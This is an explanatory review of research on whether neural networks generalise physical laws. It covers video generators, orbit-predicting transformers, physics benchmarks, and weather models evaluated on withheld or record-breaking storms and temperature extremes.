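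These percentages come from a much more lenient test than the speed measurements. The judges went by first impressions, so a ball that bounced at a slightly wrong angle could easily pass. The results show that more variety makes new combinations look plausible, but they don't measure how accurate the predicted motions were.

### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues trained a network on videos of balls moving right at speeds from 2.5 to 4, then showed it slower balls. In the videos it generated, the balls sped up towards the training speeds. A second network was also trained on mirror images of these videos, in which the balls moved left. When this network was shown a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. The mirrored videos were physically correct, so they shouldn't have caused this error in a network that had learned that a ball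 keeps its velocity.

Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, meaning that the network imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. It isn't clear what counts as similar. A ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so imitating the example with the nearest velocity would not have reversed the ball's direction.

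To find out which features determine the match, the researchers tested features in pairs. For example, they trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so that a blue ball turned into a blue square. Similar tests with other pairs gave a consistent order of priority, with colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape. The order stayed the same when they swapped the component that compresses the video frames for one from another generator.

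In every training video, the object kept its colour and shape, so the data fit both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects are always round.

The order of priority depended on the sizes, speeds and shapes used. When Kang and colleagues used a continuous range of sizes and speeds instead of two extremes, the networks often preserved both features of a new combination, with only slight shifts. When they replaced the square with a ring, the networks sometimes changed the colour instead of the shape. Their explanation is that the network makes whichever change alters the image least. Turning a ball into a square affects a few pixels near the corners, whereas turning a ring into a ball requires filling the whole centre. This fits the results, but they haven't tested it with a precise measure of image change.

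Copying can still produce correct videos of new events. One network was trained on videos of a square moving while a ball stayed still, and of a ball bouncing off a wall while a square stayed still. It correctly predicted the motion when both moved at once. In another experiment, the training videos of balls bouncing off a wall never included a red one, and in some tests a red ball vanished after a collision.

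### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues asked whether their orbit-predicting transformer could use what it had learned for a new task. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses, but Newton's laws also apply to problems other than orbits. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, which is compatible with either Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's.

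Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, begins with a theory that the network may have learned. In Newton's mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They create 100 small artificial tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of the state variables. The weights differ from task to task. They then train a fresh copy of the trained network further on each task's examples.

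This produces 100 versions of the network, all of which receive the same new orbits. If the original network represents orbits by their Newtonian state, each version should give similar answers for orbits in nearly the same state and usually give different answers for orbits in very different states. For comparison, the experimenters give the same tasks to an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

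The transformer was then trained further to output forces, using one per cent of the correct values in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. The oracle, a simple method that looked up the two most similar true states, predicted them well. In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best described the transformer's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out distance. When the same program analysed the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

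Missing information about mass is unlikely to explain the failure. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a small planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. To reduce this problem in our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they supplied the correct force at two points on each test orbit. They also repeated the probe with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal their masses, and got nearly the same result.

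Their Othello experiments suggest that such networks instead learn the distinctions they need to predict the next step and lose others. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones.

Liu and colleagues replied that the orbit network failed partly because it treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Nothing in the design indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, so the network had to learn this in training, and it did so only roughly. The best linear fit from the network's codes for these symbols explained 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented inaccurately.

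Their own transformers received coordinates as ordinary numbers. They looked for the force with a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to a chosen quantity. The match with the force was 0.999 (1 is perfect) when the transformers received two past positions, and about 0.9 when they received 100. For the dimensions of the ellipse, the match was about 0.9 with two positions and about 0.999 with 100.

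The near-perfect match with the force is less surprising than it sounds. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is approximately its next position, minus twice its current position, plus its previous position, all divided by the square of the time step. A network that receives the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore has all three positions, and a linear probe only has to combine them. The task was also easier than the original one because the simulated suns all had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

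Neither experiment settles whether transformers can learn a law of gravity that they can apply elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues tested only a few training set-ups, so their result doesn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues didn't test their network with the inductive bias probe, so they haven't shown that it could use its representation of the force in a new task. For an unfamiliar system, the modeller would also have to guess how many past positions to give the network.

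### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

Commercial video generators produce scenes far more complex than simulated balls. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, each filmed from three angles. The generator receives a text description and either a single frame from just before the key event or the three seconds of video leading up to that point. In a domino experiment, for example, the first domino may be tipping but not yet touching the second. The generator then has to produce the next five seconds.

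A program compares the generated video with a recording of the real experiment, checking where and when movement occurs, how much there is and how closely the pixels match. Even careful repeats of an experiment differ slightly, so the researchers filmed each one twice. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the recording as well as a second real take does (*GEOPHYS*, 2026).

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that 69 of its 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these problems and revising the scoring, they tested six generators that start from a single image. Grok Imagine Video scored 34.8, HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored 33.4 and Wan 2.2 scored 32.2. A version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 came fourth, ahead of Sora 2 with 26.5 and P-Video with 25.3.

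These scores depend on more than physics. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 15.7, partly because its camera tended to move when it should have stayed still. A run of Sora 2 from October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the same prompts, so a product's performance can change a lot while its name stays the same. Some developers report the score of the best video out of several, as *Cosmos 3* (2026) does alongside its ordinary results, but this isn't comparable with the average of single attempts. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can also lose points for showing a different outcome that is physically possible.

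IntPhys 2 tests whether a model can recognise impossible events rather than generate possible ones. It uses matched versions of each simulated scene, one of which breaks a basic principle, such as when an object vanishes while hidden behind a screen. A model passes if it rates the impossible version as less plausible. It could do this without being able to predict how fast an object falls, so the test covers more basic physical knowledge than Newton's laws.

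A more direct way to test for a law is to measure whether a generated video obeys it. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 40 tasks. For example, a projectile launched at 45 degrees over level ground should rise to a quarter of its range if air resistance is negligible. A program tracks the object and calculates this ratio, so the test needs no recording of a real throw.

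They tested eight generators in October 2026. The best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100, MiniMax H3 came second with 54.9, and the weakest scored 18.8. A video with a small error still gets most of the marks, so the scores are not percentages of correct videos. In one of the pendulum tasks, for instance, a measured relationship that is off by 20 per cent gets half marks.

All eight generators scored above 93 on connected vessels, where the water settles at the same level, but they averaged only 26.6 on free fall. Every free-fall video passed a check that the objects remained visible and consistent, which contributed 12 to 15 points. The physical measurements alone, rescaled to 100, averaged only about 14 to 17. These results support the argument by Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, that visual realism is an unreliable sign that a model has captured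 the dynamics.

Gao and colleagues checked their measuring programs on animations that obeyed the laws, and these animations scored 97.5 on average. Generated videos are probably harder to measure than clean animations. When ranking pairs of videos, the programs agreed with human judges 52 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 57 per cent of the time. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding large differences between generators or tasks than small ones.

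### Getting the law wrong or misreading the scene

A model that has learned the right law can still make a wrong prediction. To predict a real collision, it also needs the objects' masses and bounciness, which may be hard to see. Kang and colleagues found scenes in which a ball was almost exactly as wide as the gap below it, so a difference of about one pixel determined whether the ball fell through. The generated video showed a plausible but incorrect outcome. A physical simulator that took its measurements from the same frames could make the same mistake.

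Supplying the values that the network would otherwise have to infer can help separate these failures. Kang and colleagues gave one network the starting state of two colliding balls as numbers, along with the video frames. Its errors outside the training range became slightly larger, which suggests that reading sizes and speeds from the pixels wasn't the main problem. The test isn't conclusive, because an extreme speed is also unfamiliar to the network as a number.

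Another way is to test a relationship that holds whatever the unknown values are. In free fall without air resistance, the distance fallen is proportional to the square of the time, regardless of the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture. A generator that consistently used the wrong strength of gravity would still pass the test by Gao and colleagues, so unless tracking errors are to blame, the low scores suggest that the generators fail to reproduce the law itself. Physics-IQ can't separate this failure from a wrong value for gravity, because either would make the video differ from the recording.

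A network may also have learned several versions of a law and apply the wrong one. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* that networks tend to predict using rules that were common in training, even when a video shows that a rare rule applies. Their benchmark, TailWorld, simulates collisions between objects that always look the same but differ in bounciness, mass ratio or both. The network first sees an example video of a collision, which reveals how the objects behave. It then sees half a second of a new scene governed by the same rule, before anything has collided, and must predict the next five seconds.

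For each new scene, the simulator produces one future that follows the rule shown in the example video and another that follows a rule common in training. Comparing the network's prediction with both shows whether an error is a shift towards the common rule or a general inaccuracy. The experimenters make the common rule 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent as the rare one, while keeping the expected number of rare examples the same. They also vary the length of the example video, which helps to distinguish a network that fails to use good evidence from one that has too little evidence.

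The common rule is the better guess when the example video is ambiguous and the rare rule is as uncommon in use as it was in training. Favouring it causes errors when the video clearly shows the rare rule, or when rare conditions occur more often in use than in training. For instance, a robot that has mostly handled rigid objects may need to respond correctly to the first soft one.

Xiao and colleagues propose RIFT, which represents each rule as a short list of numbers and estimates those numbers from the example video. It then compares the estimate with the rules from training, and a setting controls how much weight a rule's frequency in training gets. At a setting of 1, a rule that was 16 times as common starts with 16 times the weight, while at 0 frequency has no influence. RIFT improved predictions across different degrees of imbalance, including predictions for rare rules. However, some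 of the improvement may come from physics built into the method, which assumes that objects keep their velocity and learns only the corrections.

A physical model has a clear advantage in this test. With the law of collisions already written in, it can calculate two objects' mass ratio and bounciness from their speeds and directions before and after one collision. The calculation works equally well for common and rare values, as long as the measurements are accurate and the law fits the objects.

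## Testing a weather model by withholding severe storms from its training

In simulated mechanics, experimenters can generate any case and withhold it from training. The atmosphere has only one recorded history, but they can still choose which parts of it a model trains on.

### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each cell. It steps these values forward a few minutes at a time using the equations of fluid motion and heat, with parameterisations to approximate processes too small for the grid. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Comparisons use either its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, or its ensemble, IFS-ENS.

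A learned weather model uses a neural network instead of physical equations. FourCastNet (2022) takes in 20 global atmospheric variables and predicts their values six hours later. Its grid cells are about 28 kilometres across at the equator. A five-day forecast takes twenty steps, each starting from the previous step's output. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones.

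Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Observations leave large gaps, so ECMWF runs a version of its physical model over past decades and repeatedly adjusts it to fit the measurements. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that learned models generally get their starting states in a similar way. Learned models therefore depend on physical models even when they produce better forecasts than physical models do.

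### Why remove storms instead of waiting for one

If a learned model badly underestimates a record-breaking storm, it may have lacked similar examples in training. But the storm may also have been hard for any model to predict, or the model may underestimate all strong storms, however many it trained on. A good forecast is just as hard to interpret, because a similar storm may have occurred elsewhere in the training data.

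To separate these explanations, an experimenter can train one version of a network on the full record and another on a record without strong storms, then have both forecast the same storms from the same starting states. If their forecasts differ by more than those of networks retrained on the same data, the training data must be the cause.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, describe an early test of this kind from 2019. Scher and Messori used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three chaotic equations, as a simple stand-in for the weather. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but when they left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

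### Forecasting Category 5 storms from weaker ones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones (the storms known as hurricanes or typhoons) from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. This made strong cyclones artificial "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the lowest sea-level pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Average sea-level pressure is about 1013 hPa, and a lower central pressure means a stronger storm.

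They made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the total |
| Random control | The same number, spread over the year in the same way, but none with a strong storm |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
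| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The threshold of 988 hPa roughly corresponds to a Category 3 storm in ERA5, so the second set still contained Category 1 and 2 storms. Removing a snapshot also removes the weather everywhere else at that moment. The random control tests whether losing a quarter of the data matters on its own. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, each starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

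The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which the researchers treated as Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts per training set for each starting time. According to the paper's supplement, *Supporting Information* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), one of the 20 storms never happened, and the physical model behind ERA5 had produced it by mistake. The test compares forecasts with ERA5, which may differ from what happened in the real atmosphere.

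Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023, is a typical case. The networks trained on the full set and on the random control predicted this rapid strengthening about a day late, and Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all their forecasts. In all the forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened slowly, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five days.

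Across all 20 storms, the result depended on when the forecast began. When it began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms did reasonably well for the first day, but then the strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it began a day after the crossing, the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, and the networks predicted that it would weaken. Kang and colleagues saw something similar in their video networks, which predicted that slow balls would speed up towards the speeds used in training. A few storm forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout was becoming unstable and would soon have broken down.

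Part of the weakening might come from the training method. Sun and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs to keep the rollouts stable, as Liu and colleagues did for planetary orbits. A network that has learned to correct noisy inputs might also treat a real storm stronger than any in its training data as an error and weaken it. Sun and colleagues report that the noise was essential for stability, so the test would be hard to repeat without it.

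The networks trained without strong storms still matched the others on average scores for global and tropical weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A weather agency that checked only these scores would have had no reason to distrust the networks, even though they would have forecast a devastating storm as a moderate one.

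The experiment compares versions of FourCastNet only with one another, not with a physical model such as IFS. The equations of motion in IFS don't have to be fitted to strong storms, but its parameterisations contain tuned constants. A matching test for IFS would retune those constants without using any strong storms.

### Which storms can stand in for the missing ones

The networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better. They predicted strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, from both starting times, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on everything for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, but they were usually less accurate, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. This partial success surprised Sun and colleagues, because a network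 could have inferred location from its inputs and learned a separate rule for each ocean.

Strong storms from outside the tropics didn't help in the same way. The training set without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, all from mid-latitude cyclones. But tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and their strongest winds circle close to the centre, whereas mid-latitude cyclones get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air and have a different wind pattern. In ERA5, tropical winds increase markedly as the pressure falls below 1000 hPa, while mid-latitude winds are often light even when the pressure is low.

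The training data therefore included pressures of 965 hPa, but not in combination with tropical winds. Sun and colleagues infer this explanation from the statistics of the two kinds of storm. They didn't test it by training more networks, for example on data without the mid-latitude cyclones. If they are right, checking one variable at a time can't show whether a storm lies outside the training distribution.

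### Checking the wind against the pressure

A network that had learned the physics of tropical cyclones should produce wind and pressure fields that fit together. Above the layer of air that friction with the surface slows down, the average wind circling the centre approximately satisfies the gradient-wind balance,

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

V is the wind speed around the storm's centre, r is the distance from the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, such as 500 hPa. Z falls towards the centre, and its slope, ∂Z/∂r, measures how strongly the pressure difference pushes air inwards. The terms on the right are the centrifugal effect of moving in a circle and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation, whose strength f depends on latitude.

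For example, a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre and at 20 degrees north, needs an inward acceleration of 0.05 + 0.0025 metres per second squared. The surface of equal pressure must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards to provide it. If a forecast had only half that slope, the balanced wind would be 35 metres per second, and a forecast wind of 50 would be inconsistent with the pressure.

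The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied the balance at all distances from the centre, as expected of data produced largely by a physical model. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The wind calculated from the forecast pressure was about as strong as the forecast wind, but it peaked too far from the centre.

The networks trained on the full record broke the balance between wind and pressure about as badly as those trained without strong storms, although they forecast Category 5 storms far better. They had learned to predict the strengthening without learning the balance. This suggests that forcing a network to obey the balance might not fix its forecasts of unseen storms, since the missing examples seem to matter more.

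### Dubai's rain and the difference a place makes

A storm in Dubai on 16 April 2024 appeared to contradict the hurricane result. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, rainfall around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres there during the models' training period.

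*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three learned models forecast this storm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 millimetres. GraphCast predicted more than 40 millimetres even eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right but predicted only about 25 millimetres five days ahead, and 44 one day ahead.

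A model could forecast such rain by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai, or by what the paper calls translocation, which is learning from equally strong or stronger storms in other places. The paper favours translocation. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had produced up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours during the training period. Neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented around Dubai, but their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture northwards, had previously occurred only in other regions.

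Retraining GraphCast from scratch was impractical, so the researchers trained the existing model further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours. GraphCast then under-forecast the Dubai rain, which shows that what it learned about storms elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai. However, the altered data still contained powerful storms, with falsely low rainfall, so it trained the network to predict no more than 30 millimetres from such storms. In the hurricane experiment, the strong storms were absent from the training data. The Dubai test is therefore weaker evidence about what a network does when it has no relevant examples.

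To look for extrapolation, the researchers examined the five heaviest comparable rainfalls of 2020 to 2023, which brought roughly 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its global training data included heavier rainfalls than these. This is partly because networks tend to smooth out small, intense features, which FuXi did more than GraphCast. The smoothing could also hide some ability to extrapolate, so the paper reports no evidence of extrapolation but does not rule it out.

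Dubai doesn't show that learned models have an advantage over physical ones either. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the event quite accurately.

### Artificial disturbances and manufactured storms

Altering the starting state is another way to create an unseen condition. Sun and colleagues cite Hakim and Masanam's *Dynamical tests of a deep-learning weather prediction model* (2024), in which learned models correctly predicted how the atmosphere would respond to small, localised disturbances. The disturbances were quite unlike any pattern in the training data, but they weren't extreme. This fits with the finding that models can apply what they learn about storms in one ocean to another. A network may handle familiar wind speeds and pressures in an unfamiliar arrangement but still fail when the values are more extreme.

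Larger changes gave worse results. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a test on the 2017 storm that struck the area around California's Oroville Dam. The researchers gave learned models an altered climate and compared their responses with a physical model's. When the alteration was stronger, two models of FourCastNet's type lost almost all of the resulting difference within 24 hours. Like the networks that weakened strong storms, they drifted back towards the weather they had trained on.

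Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a model to search for storms that nobody has recorded. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and looked for a small change in the starting state that would send it into the US east coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The program ran a 48-hour forecast, calculated how each starting value affected the storm's strength at a chosen point on the coast, adjusted the values slightly and repeated this 1,000 times. Penalties kept the changes small and discouraged abrupt shifts in the first hour.

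The search found a storm with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size produced a similar storm. Most of the effect came from altering the weather around the hurricane, especially a trough of low pressure that later merged with it.

This doesn't contradict the failure of FourCastNet. Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates large-scale air motion from physical equations and adds learned corrections. Their search used a version with a grid spacing of 2.8 degrees, or about 300 kilometres, which is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. In the ordinary forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly 985 to 990 hPa when the real storm's was about 930 to 935. The manufactured storm also can't be checked against a recorded outcome, and the method doesn't estimate how likely it is. The search is useful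 for exploring what might happen, but it tests generalisation much less strictly than a withheld storm with a known outcome.

### Other models and other kinds of weather

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was available and took relatively little computing power to train. They expect newer models to share its weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but haven't tested this. They studied only tropical cyclones, and models may be able to learn other extremes, such as heatwaves, from milder examples.

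FourCastNet is deterministic, so it gives one forecast for each starting state. Newer probabilistic models learn a range of possible outcomes and might give some probability to a storm stronger than any in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) and *Beyond the record* (2026) report good results from such models on the cyclones of 2025 and on record-breaking weather, but those models' training data included strong storms. No one appears to have retrained a probabilistic global model with the strong storms removed.

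*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes the closest later experiment, which concerns rainfall. Its model, StormGen, takes six hours of rainfall and generates an ensemble of possible continuations of the storm. Its developers withheld extreme storms from training, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and StormGen still generated storms beyond the limit of its training data. However, they also set it to produce extreme storms, which a forecaster wouldn't know to do in advance, so the result doesn't show that StormGen can recognise when such a storm is coming.

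The hurricane researchers also tried adding simulated extreme events to the training data. According to their press release, carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), as few as five can substantially improve forecasts of unseen extreme events. The release gives no measurements. If the result holds up, a learned model could forecast some unprecedented storms, but only because a physical model had first simulated examples of them.

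Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested how a learned model and a physical model could be used together. They trained a network on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model, and had it estimate how often severe heatwaves occur. They then checked its estimates against 50,000 PlaSim simulations. By itself, the network was wrong even about heatwaves that occur every few decades, so extrapolation beyond its training data wasn't the only cause of its errors.

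The same network worked well for selecting which physical simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 PlaSim simulations at once, used the network to forecast which were heading towards a heatwave, copied those and stopped others, and corrected the probabilities for this selection. The estimates were accurate even for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years, and the rarest events needed as little as about a hundredth of the usual computation. The network only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim's equations produced the heatwaves.

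## Comparing forecasts of record-breaking weather fairly

Retraining a learned weather model without strong storms shows how much it relies on having seen them, but not whether a physical model would have done better. To compare the two kinds of model directly, researchers need weather that was new to the learned model. They usually choose records, meaning moments that were hotter, colder or windier than any in the training data for that place. In 2026, two groups analysed forecasts for 2020 from the same four models and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

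### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, with three learned models: GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They divided all land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record, so a mild January day could set a heat record if the cell had no January day as warm in the earlier period.

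For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, either midnight or noon UTC, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records. About one temperature value in 1,100 was a heat record.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for all three kinds of record, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days of a forecast. The results for 2018 were similar.

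The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were usually too mild when a record occurred. This shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and its shortfall for heat and wind grew much less than that of the learned models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data, whereas physical laws impose no such limit. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that Fischer told Carbon Brief the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

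Selecting cases by their outcome can favour a model that predicts too many extremes, because the sample excludes its false alarms. The researchers therefore also selected cases by forecast, taking those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors. However, this sample was much smaller and left out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

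They also measured precision (the share of predicted records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that a model predicted). They could trade one for the other by shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down. HRES had higher precision than the learned models at the same recall. This comparison is stronger evidence than the errors on observed records because it counts false alarms, and the shift compensates for forecasts that are consistently too mild.

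### Why an average never breaks a record

The three learned models are deterministic, and their training favours forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. With squared error, the best forecast is the conditional mean, which is the average of the outcomes that could follow from the known starting state.

Suppose that temperatures of 38 and 42 degrees are equally likely tomorrow, and the local record is 41. A model that always forecasts the conditional mean, 40 degrees, never predicts a record in this situation and is 2 degrees too low whenever one occurs. Yet it has learned the situation perfectly, including the 50% chance of a record. A single run of a physical model produces one of the possible outcomes instead of their average. If each run is a random draw, the model predicts records at the right frequency, though often on the wrong days. The table compares these forecasts with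 one that always exaggerates.

| Forecast | How often it predicts a record | Root mean square error on record days | Root mean square error on all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | Never | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 38 or 42, drawn at random | Half the time | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Always 42 | Always | 0 | 2.8 |

Judging forecasts only on days when a record was set can make an exaggerated forecast look perfect, and it rewards forecasters for predicting extremes all the time. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

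The growing shortfall can also arise without a cap. Suppose that 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 degrees are equally likely, so the conditional mean is still 40. Outcomes above 41 average 43, so a forecast of 40 is 3 degrees too low on average in those cases. If we keep only outcomes above 43, it is 4 degrees too low. The forecast hasn't changed, but we are comparing it with more extreme outcomes. *Beyond the record* proves that, for a fixed state of knowledge, raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall. Real data mix many situations, so the shortfall doesn't have to grow steadily, but its growth alone is not evidence of a cap.

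The same averaging affects longer forecasts. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six learned models 10 to 15 days ahead. Several matched or beat physical forecasts on temperature error, but blurred the weather map in doing so. Most underestimated peak heat, and ECMWF's physical model predicted a larger share of the heat extremes than any of the six.

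### What smoothing leaves unexplained

Smoothing explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but it doesn't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. On record days in the example, the random run is exactly right half the time and 4 degrees too low the other half. Its average shortfall is 2 degrees, the same as the conditional mean's, but its average squared error is larger. Smoothing should also matter least in forecasts a day or two ahead, when fewer outcomes are possible, yet that was when HRES had its largest advantage.

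In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) say that HRES's error is low because a single physical run isn't pulled towards the average. But they also found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physical ensemble, IFS-ENS, for more than 80 per cent of heat records. A run drawn at random from the ensemble would be warmer than that average only about half the time. HRES must therefore either contain extra information about these events or be systematically warmer in the places where they occur. One possible reason is its finer grid, which represented mountains and coasts in more detail than the ensemble's grid did in 2022.

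HRES also predicts too many heat records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that it predicted about 1.5 for every one that occurred in 2022. It therefore gains from a test that includes only the heat records that occurred, as the forecast of "always 42" does. Overprediction can't be the whole explanation, because HRES predicted cold and wind records at about the right rate.

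Another part of the explanation is the data that researchers treat as the truth, which is either ERA5 or HRES-fc0 (the estimate of the current weather from which each HRES forecast starts). In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 to identify records and measure the learned models' errors, but used HRES-fc0 to measure HRES's errors. This common practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets.

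Judging the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0 can distort a comparison of records. Choosing the highest values in ERA5 tends to pick out moments when ERA5 itself was too high. The learned models are then judged against those inflated values, while HRES is judged against data that may not share the same errors. Zhang and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 for the heat and cold records identified in ERA5, and suggested this kind of selection as a possible reason. They also note that HRES is at a disadvantage because the ERA5 states from which the learned models start include observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three for HRES.

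*Beyond the record* compares every model against the same data. It revisits the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and uses ERA5 to select the records, this time relative to 1979–2019. The table gives the root mean square errors, in degrees, for heat records forecast two days ahead.

| Model | Measured against ERA5 | Measured against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
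| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

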